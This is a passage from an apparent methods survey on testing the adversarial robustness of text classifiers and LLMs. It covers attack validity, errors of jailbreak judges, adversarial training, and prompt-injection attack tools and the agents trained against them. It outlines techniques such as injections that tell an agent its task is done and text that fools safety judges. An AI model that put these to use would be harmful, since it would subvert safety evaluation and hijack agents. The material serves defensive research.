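Given BERT's clean accuracy of 94.5%, its accuracy under attack would rise from 19% to about 56%. This is only an illustration, because the 51% is an average over TCAB's sentiment datasets and all of its attacks. A real correction needs labels for the texts in the test.

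Even with the right labels, 41% would be a lower limit on how often a valid attack is possible, because TextFooler stops at the first text that fools the classifier. If that text is invalid, a longer search might have found a valid one.

The alternative is to make the attack stricter. Morris and colleagues did this with TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between a word and its replacement and to 0.98 between the original and edited sentences, and rejected any edit the grammar checker flagged. The average meaning scores rose to about 4, and the attack success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15% on five datasets. But strict thresholds also exclude good edits. Hauser and colleagues found that their workers accepted some swaps with lower similarity scores, so the 5–15% may understate how vulnerable BERT is.

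### How invalid texts change rankings

The share of invalid texts differs between attacks and between defences, so counting them as successes can change the rankings. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because it accepted looser synonyms, not because it had a better search method. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same rules for acceptable edits, GeneticAttack succeeded more often (95.0% against 91.1% under loose rules, and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones), though it used more than 40 times as many queries.

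Invalid attack texts can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a test set has 510 valid texts and 490 that are obvious nonsense. Detector A catches 90% of the nonsense and 30% of the valid texts, for a total of 594. Detector B catches 40% of the nonsense and 60% of the valid texts, for a total of 502. A has the better overall score, although B catches twice as many of the valid texts, which are the ones that matter.

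Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest this is a realistic worry. They tested a detector that looks for unusually rare words in place of common ones. On hateful and offensive tweets, it caught 86% of TextFooler's texts and 90% of those from PWWS. Annotators scored each attack from 0 to 2 for how well it preserved abusive meaning, and gave these two 0.87 and 0.94. The detector caught only 12% of the texts from a light version of the typo attack DeepWordBug, which scored 1.45. BERT-Attack doesn't fit the pattern, since it scored only 0.35 but the detector caught just 34% of its texts. The detector was also designed for word swaps, so it would probably have missed many typos however readable they were.

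Invalid texts can also raise a classifier's score when it misses a change in meaning. In the TCAB text where "enthusiastic" replaced "amateurish", the stored label is still "negative". A defence that makes the classifier less sensitive to single words would score better on this text by wrongly predicting "negative".

### A procedure for checking validity

An automatic similarity threshold is an easy first filter. It should compare each edited text with the original. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler instead compared each edit with the version one swap earlier, which let the text drift. Fixing this, with the thresholds unchanged, cut TextFooler's ASR from 85% to 25% on news stories and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. A threshold applies only to the similarity model it was chosen for, because different models score on different scales.

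No threshold can replace human checks. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with their opposites lowered the sentence similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. In an example from *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020), "Two men are sitting down" becomes "Two women are standing down" and still passes the similarity check. The classifier under attack correctly changed its answer, so the error was in the similarity model. Grammar checkers also miss errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker that Morris and colleagues had used found only 0.97 errors. TFAdjusted's reported grammar error rate of 0% therefore shows only that this checker found no errors.

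The next step is to have people label a random sample of the successes, drawn separately for each attack and dataset. To judge whether an edit changed the correct label, raters should see only the edited text, without the stored label or the model's answer. Including some unedited texts shows how often the raters agree with the stored labels. Control questions with obvious answers also help. Hauser and colleagues included pairs such as "sofa" and "couch". In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, and the researchers then rewrote the instructions.

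The corrected ASR is more precise when more successes are labelled. If 51 of 100 labelled successes are valid, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and the corrected ASR in the example above could be from 33% to 48%. Labelling 400 successes instead of 100 halves the margin.

The tester should report results for the valid texts alongside the results for all texts. The same valid texts can serve for every defence if the attack set is fixed, but re-running the attack against each defence produces different texts, so each defence needs its own sample checked for validity. A stronger defence may force the attack to change more words before it succeeds, which would make more of the attack's successes invalid. Applying the same correction for invalid texts to every defence would then make the stronger one look worse than it is.

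### When an attack needs to be subtle

Chen and colleagues object to researchers' insistence on small, fluent edits because someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and be understood, and doesn't care if readers notice odd spelling. They therefore rank fooling the filter, preserving the harmful message and using few queries above small edits and good grammar.

This argument doesn't excuse attacks that destroy the message. BERT-Attack fooled the classifier on 57% of hateful and offensive tweets in their tests, but its score of 0.35 out of 2 means that most of the abusive meaning had gone. The dispute is really about whether edits may be visible, and the answer depends on the purpose of the test:

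- For an abuse filter, the harmful message has to survive. Visible typos and strange additions are acceptable.
- If the attacker also has to deceive a reader, as with fake news, scam emails or a plagiarised essay, the text has to be fluent and unsuspicious as well.
- If the test is about reliability on ordinary input, or the texts will serve as training data, the label has to stay the same and the text should resemble something people would write.

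### How often automatic judges are wrong

Almost any string can serve as a jailbreak prompt, so evaluators check the response rather than the prompt. Early studies counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if it was useless or off topic. Most studies now use an LLM or a trained classifier as the judge, but these judges sometimes count failed attacks as successes and successful attacks as failures.

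*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on the same human-labelled responses. On 400 responses that included refusals, the best judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. It breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. A second set contained 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals, of which people had marked 73 as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge, running on a different underlying model from the original, was 85.5% accurate on this set, while marking every response as a failure would have been 78% accurate. The judge's other scores imply that it marked about 85 responses as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Because these errors partly cancelled out, the measured ASR was 26%, compared with a true ASR of 22%.

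Other judges miss real jailbreaks more often than they flag false ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an audit of 600 responses in which a combination of three automatic evaluators agreed with people 89.0% of the time. The evaluators had a false positive rate of 2.3% but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. They missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cyber security. At the overall error rates, a true ASR of 30% would appear as about 25%.

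*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results, from testing four judges on 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% on another's, compared with 88% on Mu's first set. Much of the difference arises because people labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the clear refusals that are easy to mark. The results therefore show how the judges perform on difficult cases, rather than their accuracy over a whole test.

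A judge's false alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and an attack collects 100 independent harmless responses to a request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Best-of-N, one such attack, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the response that a judge rates as most harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared attacks on one small model and found that Best-of-N had the highest measured attack success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

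Attackers can also target the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites 2025 research in which optimised text made judges mark every harmful response as safe, and an apologetic opening shifted their preferences by up to 98%. Some models produce answers that sound harmful but contain nothing usable, and a judge can mistakenly mark these as harmful. Adding judges is not a reliable solution, since on some requests all four judges agreed and were wrong.

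### Auditing a judge by hand

If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can work backwards from the measured ASR:

true ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

*ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long jailbreak conversations, reports the counts needed to correct a measured ASR for judge errors. Of 279 hand-labelled responses, the judge correctly flagged 104 and missed 18, and it correctly cleared 142 and wrongly flagged 15. Its TPR is therefore 104/122, or 85%, and its FPR is 15/157, or just under 10%. At these rates, a measured ASR of 60% corresponds to a true rate of about 67%, and a measured 20% to about 14%. This judge therefore makes weak defences look better than they are and strong ones look worse, even though it flagged 119 responses in the labelled sample, close to the 122 real successes.

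The formula works only if the error rates are the same in the new test, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that they vary with the attack and the model. Auditing a sample from each combination of attack and defence is safer. Before looking at any responses, the tester should write down what counts as success, especially for partial answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Other judges require useful information, so the same responses can produce different success rates.

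The sample should include responses that the judge cleared as well as ones it flagged, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal successes the judge missed. At least two people should label each response without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the defence, and the tester should report how often they agree.

The tester then has to weight the results. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 1,000 responses, and people label 100 flagged and 100 cleared ones. They find 70 real successes among the flagged responses and 5 among the cleared ones. The estimated total is

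200 × 0.70 + 800 × 0.05 = 180,

so the true ASR is about 18%, compared with a measured 20%. Without the weights, the judge would seem to have missed 5 of 75 successes, or 7%. With them, it missed an estimated 40 of 180, or 22%. If the judge flags only a few responses, people can check all of them.

The judge needs a new audit when a defence is added, because the defence can change how responses look. For example, one method trains a model to produce meaningless text in response to harmful requests, and a judge exposed only to ordinary refusals and answers may misclassify that text.

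## Testing models trained on adversarial examples

Developers can train a model on valid attack texts as well as test it on them. The model usually gets better at resisting the attack that produced the texts. It may improve much less against other attacks, so a test has to include the original attack and others.

### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to keep its average loss low. The loss L is a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training instead uses the loss on the worst version of each text that an attacker could produce. In symbols, it looks for

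min over θ of E[ max over x′ ∈ A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

Here x is a training text, y is its label, A(x) is the set of edited versions the attacker may produce, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximization is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimization trains the model against that attack.

The inner search takes the most computation. A text of N words, each with M possible substitutes, has (M + 1)^N − 1 edited versions (Yoo and Qi, 2021, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*). For a 44-word news story with 50 substitutes per word, that is about 10⁷⁵. Attacks search only a tiny fraction of these versions, but TextFooler still took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDb reviews in Yoo and Qi's tests. At that speed, one pass over their 20,000 training reviews would take four days. The objective strictly requires a new search after every update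 to the model, which would take too long, so developers use one of three shortcuts.

### Three shortcuts

**Adding stored examples.** In adversarial data augmentation, the developer trains a model normally, attacks it once, adds the successful attack texts to the training data with their original labels, and trains again. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the simplest and most common form of adversarial training for text. Its weakness is that the attack ran against the old model, and the retrained model may have different weak points.

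**Perturbing word embeddings.** Gradients are hard to use on words, but they work well on embeddings, the numbers that represent each word inside the model. Write X for the embeddings of a text, δ for a shift in them and b for the largest shift allowed. The objective becomes

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ b of L(θ, X + δ, y) ].

Projected gradient descent (PGD) shifts the embedding in several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks the shift whenever it exceeds b. FreeLB and TA-VAT are variants. This search is much faster than swapping words, but it still slows training. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) found that training took 4 to 10 times as long with PGD and 2 to 3 times as long with FreeLB. A shifted embedding also usually matches no real word, so the model trains mostly on inputs that no attacker could type. ASCC and DNE keep the shift within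 the region spanned by a word's synonyms, but they need a synonym list.

**Regenerating attacks during training.** Yoo and Qi's method, A2T, attacks the current model before each pass through the training data. It then minimises the sum of the losses on the original and attacked text, equally weighted. To save time, they stopped each round of attacks once they had new examples equal to 20% of the training data. On IMDb, larger shares did not make the model more robust. A2T ranks all the words by importance with a single gradient calculation, whereas TextFooler deletes them one at a time. This change and a smaller model for checking similarity cut the time to attack 1,000 reviews to 5,988 seconds.

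### The test procedure

A basic test has five steps:

1. Train two models from the same starting point on the same original data, one with adversarial examples and one without. Repeat this with several random seeds.
2. Measure the clean accuracy of both models.
3. Run the attack used in training against both models, on texts that neither has seen.
4. Run attacks that played no part in training against both models, including at least one that makes a different kind of edit.
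5. Compare the improvement on the training attack with the improvement on the others.

Adding almost any extra training text can make a classifier more robust, so the comparison is more informative if it includes a third model, trained on extra text that isn't adversarial. Yoo and Qi also trained BERT on roughly the same number of texts produced by ordinary augmentation, such as translating reviews into German and back. On IMDb, the A2T attack succeeded on 42.9% of texts against plain BERT, 33.1% after back-translation, 29.5% after another kind of augmentation called SSMBA, and 12.7% after A2T training. SSMBA therefore lowered the success rate by 13 points without adversarial examples, compared with 30 points for A2T training. On short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, SSMBA gave no improvement.

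Step 4 also requires deciding what counts as unseen. Raina and colleagues call an attack unseen if its examples were not used in adversarial training. By that definition, TextFooler is unseen to a model trained with A2T, even though both attacks take their substitutes from the same kind of word embedding. The change is much bigger when a model trained on typos is tested on synonym swaps. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) trains classifiers on one attack and tests them on another, with separate tables for character-based and word-based attacks. A full table would also include classifiers trained on one group and tested on the other.

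### A controlled comparison of eleven defences

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, because each team attacks its own model in its own way. Li and colleagues tested eleven defences under the same conditions, and their 2021 benchmark is still a good model to follow. They applied each defence to BERT and ran TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack against every resulting model. They used 1,000 random test texts from AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, and 1,000 from IMDb. They placed four limits on the attacks:

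- The edited text must have a similarity score of at least 0.84 with the original.
- Each word has at most 50 candidate synonyms.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words in an AG News story and 10% in an IMDb review. The stories average 44 words and the reviews 208.
- The attack may make at most 50 queries per word, or about 2,200 for an average news story and 10,400 for an average review.

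Li and colleagues also kept the attacker's synonym list from the defences, although some earlier papers had shared it. The two sides took their synonyms from different word embeddings. On AG News under TextFooler, switching DNE from its own list to the attacker's raised its accuracy under attack from 28.7% to 44.9%. The same change raised ASCC's accuracy from 28.2% to 39.0% and that of SAFER, which combines predictions for many altered copies of a text, from 31.8% to 46.6%. Even with separate lists, about 70% of the words in the defender's list were also in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list included 73% of the defender's synonyms.

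Defences like SAFER can combine predictions by counting votes or by averaging scores. Li and colleagues also made it a rule to average the scores, because vote counts hide the small changes in confidence that guide an attack such as TextFooler. With voting, SAFER's accuracy under attack on AG News jumped to 78.6%.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with AG News before the slash and IMDb after it.

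| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 / 92.1 | 19.1 / 10.3 | 23.5 / 5.3 | 27.2 / 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 / 91.9 | 38.6 / 19.0 | 43.3 / 16.1 | 42.9 / 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 / 91.9 | 37.5 / 19.0 | 36.4 / 11.5 | 39.1 / 7.6 |
| PGD | 94.7 / 93.2 | 24.8 / 26.0 | 26.7 / 18.9 | 39.4 / 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 / 93.0 | 31.6 / 29.4 | 32.9 / 22.9 | 43.9 / 21.7 |
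| TA-VAT | 94.8 / 93.0 | 31.0 / 28.2 | 34.2 / 22.8 | 45.0 / 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 / 92.0 | 31.8 / 19.2 | 36.3 / 12.7 | 42.4 / 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 / 90.4 | 28.7 / 28.0 | 28.2 / 26.5 | 42.4 / 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 / 87.8 | 28.2 / 19.4 | 37.0 / 14.1 | 32.7 / 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 / 91.5 | 31.8 / 39.5 | 41.2 / 40.0 | 39.3 / 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 / 92.3 | 37.9 / 22.0 | 45.0 / 18.0 | 49.5 / 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 / 93.2 | 51.5 / 45.3 | 55.9 / 42.9 | 41.8 / 39.9 |

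Augmentation doubled accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, from 19.1% to 38.6%, and barely reduced clean accuracy. It had an advantage, though, because the developer has to know the attack beforehand to generate the examples. It helped much less on the longer IMDb reviews, where accuracy under BERT-Attack rose only from 5.8% to 7.4% and the methods that perturb embeddings did better.

MixADA adds blends of pairs of training texts to the augmented data. Si and colleagues, who proposed it, reported that it raised RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb under TextFooler to 51.8%, compared with 12.5% for augmentation alone. When Li and colleagues tested both methods with BERT, accuracy was 19.0% for each. The two tests used different models and attack limits, so the second doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that MixADA's benefit depends heavily on the setup.

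Li and colleagues' own method, FreeLB++, did best overall. It removes the limit b and takes more steps in the inner search, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDb. It came first in five of the six tests, but did worse than ordinary FreeLB on AG News under BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues ran the other defences with the settings from their original papers, which may have put those defences at a disadvantage. Raising PGD's limit from 0.01 to 1 increased its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 21.8% to 45.2%. Few of the differences between rows are that large, so the ranking partly reflects how well each method was tuned.

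### Whether the limits are fair

Li and colleagues limit the attacks partly to keep the attack texts valid and partly because the defences would otherwise have little chance. They call attacks that make huge numbers of queries "especially unfair to defenders", because almost no model stays accurate against them. They make a similar argument for capping the share of words an attack can change.

The first reason is sound, and the limit of 50 synonyms barely weakens the attacks, because Li and colleagues chose it by allowing more and more synonyms until accuracy almost stopped falling. The second reason makes sense for ranking defences, since all of them face the same restricted attacks. But it doesn't justify treating 51.5% as the accuracy a user can expect, because a real attacker need not stop at a query cap.

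The query cap rarely affected the attacks in the benchmark. TextFooler used an average of 317 queries per AG News story against undefended BERT, far below 2,200. The cap mattered more for slower searches, including a genetic algorithm, which Li and colleagues tried but dropped because they took too long and did poorly within the limit. To test a defence against an attacker willing to run a longer search, a tester could keep the similarity and word limits, raise the query cap to several times its value, and report how far accuracy falls.

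Wang and Lin tested some of the same defences with fewer restrictions on the attacks. They used the default settings of TextAttack, a public toolkit, and attacked whole test sets instead of samples. On SST-2 film reviews, TextFooler reduced undefended BERT's accuracy to 6.6%. PGD raised that to 8.7%, FreeLB to 8.6% and TA-VAT to 10.7%. Having fewer restrictions is probably not the only reason the gains were so small, because the texts were also different and the inner search took only five steps.

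Training with a high temperature did far better in the same benchmark. This method divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which pushes the model to separate the classes more widely. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, it raised the accuracy of DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, from 9.9% to 47.8% under the TextFooler attack. Raina and colleagues, who proposed the method, measured a smaller gain on the same reviews, from 18.8% to 26.8%, after correcting for distorted confidence scores that can make an attack fail. The two studies used different settings, but some of the larger gain may be false robustness.

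Wang and Lin also note that TextAttack includes only attacks developed before 2021. Their 2025 benchmark therefore relies on TextFooler (2019) and TextBugger (2018). A defence that scores well on it has resisted well-known attacks, some of which its developers may have used while designing it.

### Attacks seen and unseen in training

Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes reviews with added examples from DeepWordBug, the typo attack. They then ran DeepWordBug and three word-swapping attacks against the retrained model.

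| Test | Ordinary training | With DeepWordBug examples | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.0% | 87.1% | −1.8 |
| DeepWordBug (seen) | 20.1% | 37.4% | +17.3 |
| TextFooler (unseen) | 17.8% | 22.4% | +4.5 |
| PWWS (unseen) | 20.4% | 26.1% | +5.7 |
| BAE (unseen) | 31.4% | 34.7% | +3.4 |

The improvement on DeepWordBug is three to five times as large as the improvement on the other attacks. A paper that tested only with DeepWordBug could report that accuracy under attack had nearly doubled. The smaller gains may be real, but the result for PWWS varied by about 2.6 points either way.

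Regenerating the attacks during training doesn't remove the gap. Yoo and Qi tested BERT, before and after A2T training, on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. The middle columns of the table below give attack success rates. For the last column, they took TextFooler examples that had fooled ordinary BERT and counted how many the A2T-trained model classified correctly.

| Dataset | A2T attack (seen) | TextFooler, run again (unseen) | Stored TextFooler texts now correct |
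|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% | 94.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 57.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 87.2% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% | 42.0% |

On Yelp, the model trained on A2T examples correctly classified 87% of the stored TextFooler texts, but a new TextFooler attack on it succeeded slightly more often than before training. Some of the improvement on stored texts would probably have appeared without adversarial training, since Si and colleagues found that retraining with a different random seed also raises accuracy on stored examples. On every dataset, the A2T attack itself succeeded much less often after training. A2T has stricter rules than TextFooler about which edits are acceptable, so the model had been trained only on examples from the more restricted attack.

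Yoo and Qi's overall conclusion is more favourable. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with two versions of A2T and tested them against four unseen attacks. The attacks' success rate fell in 59 of 64 comparisons. On IMDb, the success rate of PSO, a slower search that takes its synonyms from a different source, fell from 43.8% to 16.5%. But other falls were as small as one percentage point, so counting the improvements makes the benefit look more consistent than it is.

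Training on poor adversarial texts can also lower a model's accuracy on clean text. The second version of A2T uses a language model to suggest words that fit the context, but these often change the meaning, so training on the resulting texts teaches the model wrong labels. BERT's clean accuracy on SNLI fell from 90.3% to 87.9% with this version, but only to 90.2% with the synonym version. On the other three datasets, the synonym version slightly improved clean accuracy.

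### Training language models to resist jailbreaks

Developers also train LLMs on successful jailbreaks, and the range of attacks in the training data matters there too. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained one model to rewrite harmful requests, without showing it any known jailbreaks. They rewarded it when Llama 3.1 8B answered a rewritten request with material that matched the original request. They then trained Llama on the successful rewrites and tested it against five families of attack not used in the training.

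They scored each response with the formula

(1 − r)(c + s − 2) ÷ 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate how convincing and how specific the answer is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0 and a fully convincing, detailed answer scores 1. The average score fell by 43.2% across the five families. An otherwise identical model that trained on a single known family did not generalise in this way.

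Results varied widely around the average. Scores fell by only 20% to 28% for PAIR, which rewrites its prompts in response to refusals. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language became more effective on JailbreakBench, where their score rose from 0.040 to a still low 0.115. Among JailbreakBench's stored prompts, none of the PAIR or GCG prompts worked on the trained model, but 27.8% of the hand-written ones did.

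The equivalent of clean accuracy is how well the model handles harmless requests. Counting refusals is not enough to measure this, because a model can answer every request and still give worse answers than it did before training. The trained model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of the quality of a model's conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

### When more attacks make a worse training set

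A larger collection of working attacks does not always train a safer agent, although developers often judge an automated attack tool by how many it finds. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared two such tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each trains a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it whenever the attacked agent carries out the attacker's task. Both tools attacked agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 560 pairs of user task and attacker task from AgentDyn. PISmith succeeded on 68.8% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 33.4% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

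The researchers then trained an agent on each collection and tested it on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks that neither collection included. ChatInject is a fixed set of injections that imitate the formatting of a chat. TAP and Genetic search for a new injection, making up to about 250 attempts per case. The worst-case success rate, which is the highest among the three attacks, was 47.5% for the agent trained on the larger collection and 27.5% for the agent trained on the smaller one.

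That comparison used reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. He and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent learns to copy the actions it takes when there is no injection. They repeated both experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. The last column of the table is for a third attack tool, which they designed.

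| Model and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but each of the 40 cases accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The main comparison is 19 hijacked cases against 11, and the others differ by one or two cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the extra attacks didn't help than that they did harm. He et al. also chose unusually hard cases, where simple attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen agent, so the percentages don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in general.

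Differences in performance on ordinary tasks also complicate the comparison. Without any injections, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks completed 60.8% of AgentDojo's user tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's completed 54.6%. An agent that completes fewer user tasks may also be less able to complete the attacker's tasks. This risk is clearer in the Llama results, where supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks gave a worst-case rate of 15.0%, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 40.2% to 15.5%.

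He and colleagues attribute this to the tools repeating themselves. Once a tool finds a technique that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by applying the same technique to other tasks. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features meant to encourage variety, but these apply to the wording rather than the technique. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the tool could satisfy these features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

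To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring techniques. Another model then rated how fully those techniques explained the ChatInject attacks, and they converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool kept finding relevant techniques, the rating should have risen as its collection grew. For RL-Hammer, the rating levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and for PISmith it stopped rising early in the run.

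Two other papers found similar repetition in attack tools trained by reinforcement learning. In three runs reported in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the average distance between attacks written for the same request fell by 35% to 40%, while attacks continued to succeed. This distance measures how similar the texts are, which only roughly indicates whether they use the same technique. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that its attacker settled on a few ways of framing requests. Encouraging varied word choice did not change the main strategy, and the paper suggests rewarding varied strategies instead.

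PIPETTE's attack tool does this with a bonus for each injection:

bonus = S × (1 − C).

S is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and C is the rating of how fully known techniques explain the injection. A working injection earns a bonus of 0.1 if C is 0.9, and 0.8 if C is 0.2. Failed injections earn nothing, so the tool can't get the bonus by writing nonsense. The program updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the tool can't earn the bonus again by returning to an earlier technique.

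The agents trained on this tool's attacks had the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings. He and colleagues also developed a new training method that teaches the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. After training with both the attacks and this method, the Qwen agent completed 65.0% of user tasks without injections, slightly more than the 61.9% it completed before any training. Across three other models, the two search attacks succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 cases. Those attacks adapted to the agent's behaviour but had no instructions aimed at PIPETTE itself.

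These results support the remedy more strongly than they support the explanation. PIPETTE's tool also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, so its training sets were larger as well as more varied. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that lack of variety is the only cause, and that nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement. A more direct test would be to train agents on equal numbers of attacks from each tool, and then vary the number of techniques while keeping the number of attacks the same.

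## Testing input filters and detectors

Most input filters give each text a suspicion score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A test has to measure how well the scores separate attacks from harmless text, and how the filter performs at the threshold a developer would use.

### How filters score a text

Attacks that swap words often replace common words with rare ones. FGWS, a filter that Mozes and colleagues published in 2021, therefore replaces the rare words in a text with more common synonyms and checks how far the classifier's confidence in its original answer falls. A large fall suggests that the replacement has undone an attack.

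A perplexity filter uses a language model to estimate the probability of each word given the words before it. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ).

Ordinary wording gives a low value and odd wording a high one. Yoo and colleagues computed it with GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Their own filter, which they call robust density estimation, looks at the classifier's internal features instead of the words. BERT turns each text into 768 numbers just before it chooses a label. The filter compresses these to 100 numbers and fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the training texts of each class, leaving out the most unusual texts so that they don't distort the fit. For a new text with features z, it calculates

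(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the centre of the class and Σ describes its spread. A large value means that the text lies far from normal examples of its predicted class. Attack texts often do, because an attack usually stops as soon as the label changes, near the boundary between classes.

Spelling correction repairs text instead of flagging it, so it has no false positive rate in the usual sense. A 2019 corrector by Pruthi and colleagues, for example, guesses each intended word from its first letter, its last letter and the unordered letters in between. The tester should instead count how often correction changes the model's right answer on clean text to a wrong one, for example by altering an unusual name.

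To detect jailbreaks and prompt injection, developers mostly rely on guard models, classifiers trained on prompts labelled harmless or malicious. ProtectAI and deepset have released small ones based on DeBERTa, and Meta has released the Prompt Guard family. LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard are larger guard models built from LLMs. Researchers also train probes, simple classifiers that take an LLM's internal activations as input while it processes the prompt.

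These filters need different amounts of attack data, which affects the tests they can fairly face.

| Filter | Attack texts it needs | Fair test of unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | Any attack |
| Density | None | Any attack |
| Rare words (FGWS) | Some, to choose which words count as rare | Attacks not used to make that choice |
| Spelling correction | Misspelt words for training | Kinds of misspelling absent from training |
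| Guard models and probes | Many, for training | Attack types and datasets absent from training |

### The test procedure

1. Collect harmless text like the text the filter will meet in use. Set aside one part for choosing the threshold and another for checking it.
2. Choose the highest false positive rate that users could tolerate, and set the threshold to match it on the first part.
3. Measure the false positive rate again on the second part, and measure the share of attacks caught at the same threshold.
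4. Repeat the measurement on attack methods, and if possible whole datasets, that played no part in training or in setting the threshold.
5. Connect the filter to the model and measure what the whole system does.

The harmless text should vary in length as well as topic. *PIShield* (2025) reports that several detectors raised extremely high numbers of false alarms on two collections of long documents.

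Measuring a low false positive rate also requires a lot of harmless text. *PVDetector* (2026), a paper on filters for agents with a single purpose, compares detectors fairly by setting every adjustable threshold to flag at most one of the same 100 harmless queries, a false positive rate of 1%. If a tester picks the lowest threshold that meets this limit, there is about a one in five chance that the true rate is above 3%. The paper measures the rate again on the remaining queries, which would reveal such an error.

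This step is needed even when a filter comes with a default threshold. *PromptShield* (2025) tested the original Prompt Guard at its default of 0.5, where it caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless inputs, too many for most products. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested newer detectors on a mixture of public datasets. At their default thresholds, both versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90% of attacks. With thresholds reset to give a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors in the study caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks.

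### Three filters on the same attacks

Yoo and colleagues compared filters using AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a filter gives a randomly chosen attack text a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The table shows their results for BERT on IMDb reviews, with the share of attack texts caught at a 10% false positive rate in brackets.

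| Filter | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 76.9 (48.7) | 71.7 (37.8) | 67.3 (27.0) | 67.9 (24.5) |
| Rare words | 87.1 (84.6) | 90.8 (88.2) | 70.9 (62.1) | 78.4 (72.6) |
| Density | 97.7 (96.6) | 95.2 (87.8) | 96.9 (93.8) | 98.7 (98.8) |

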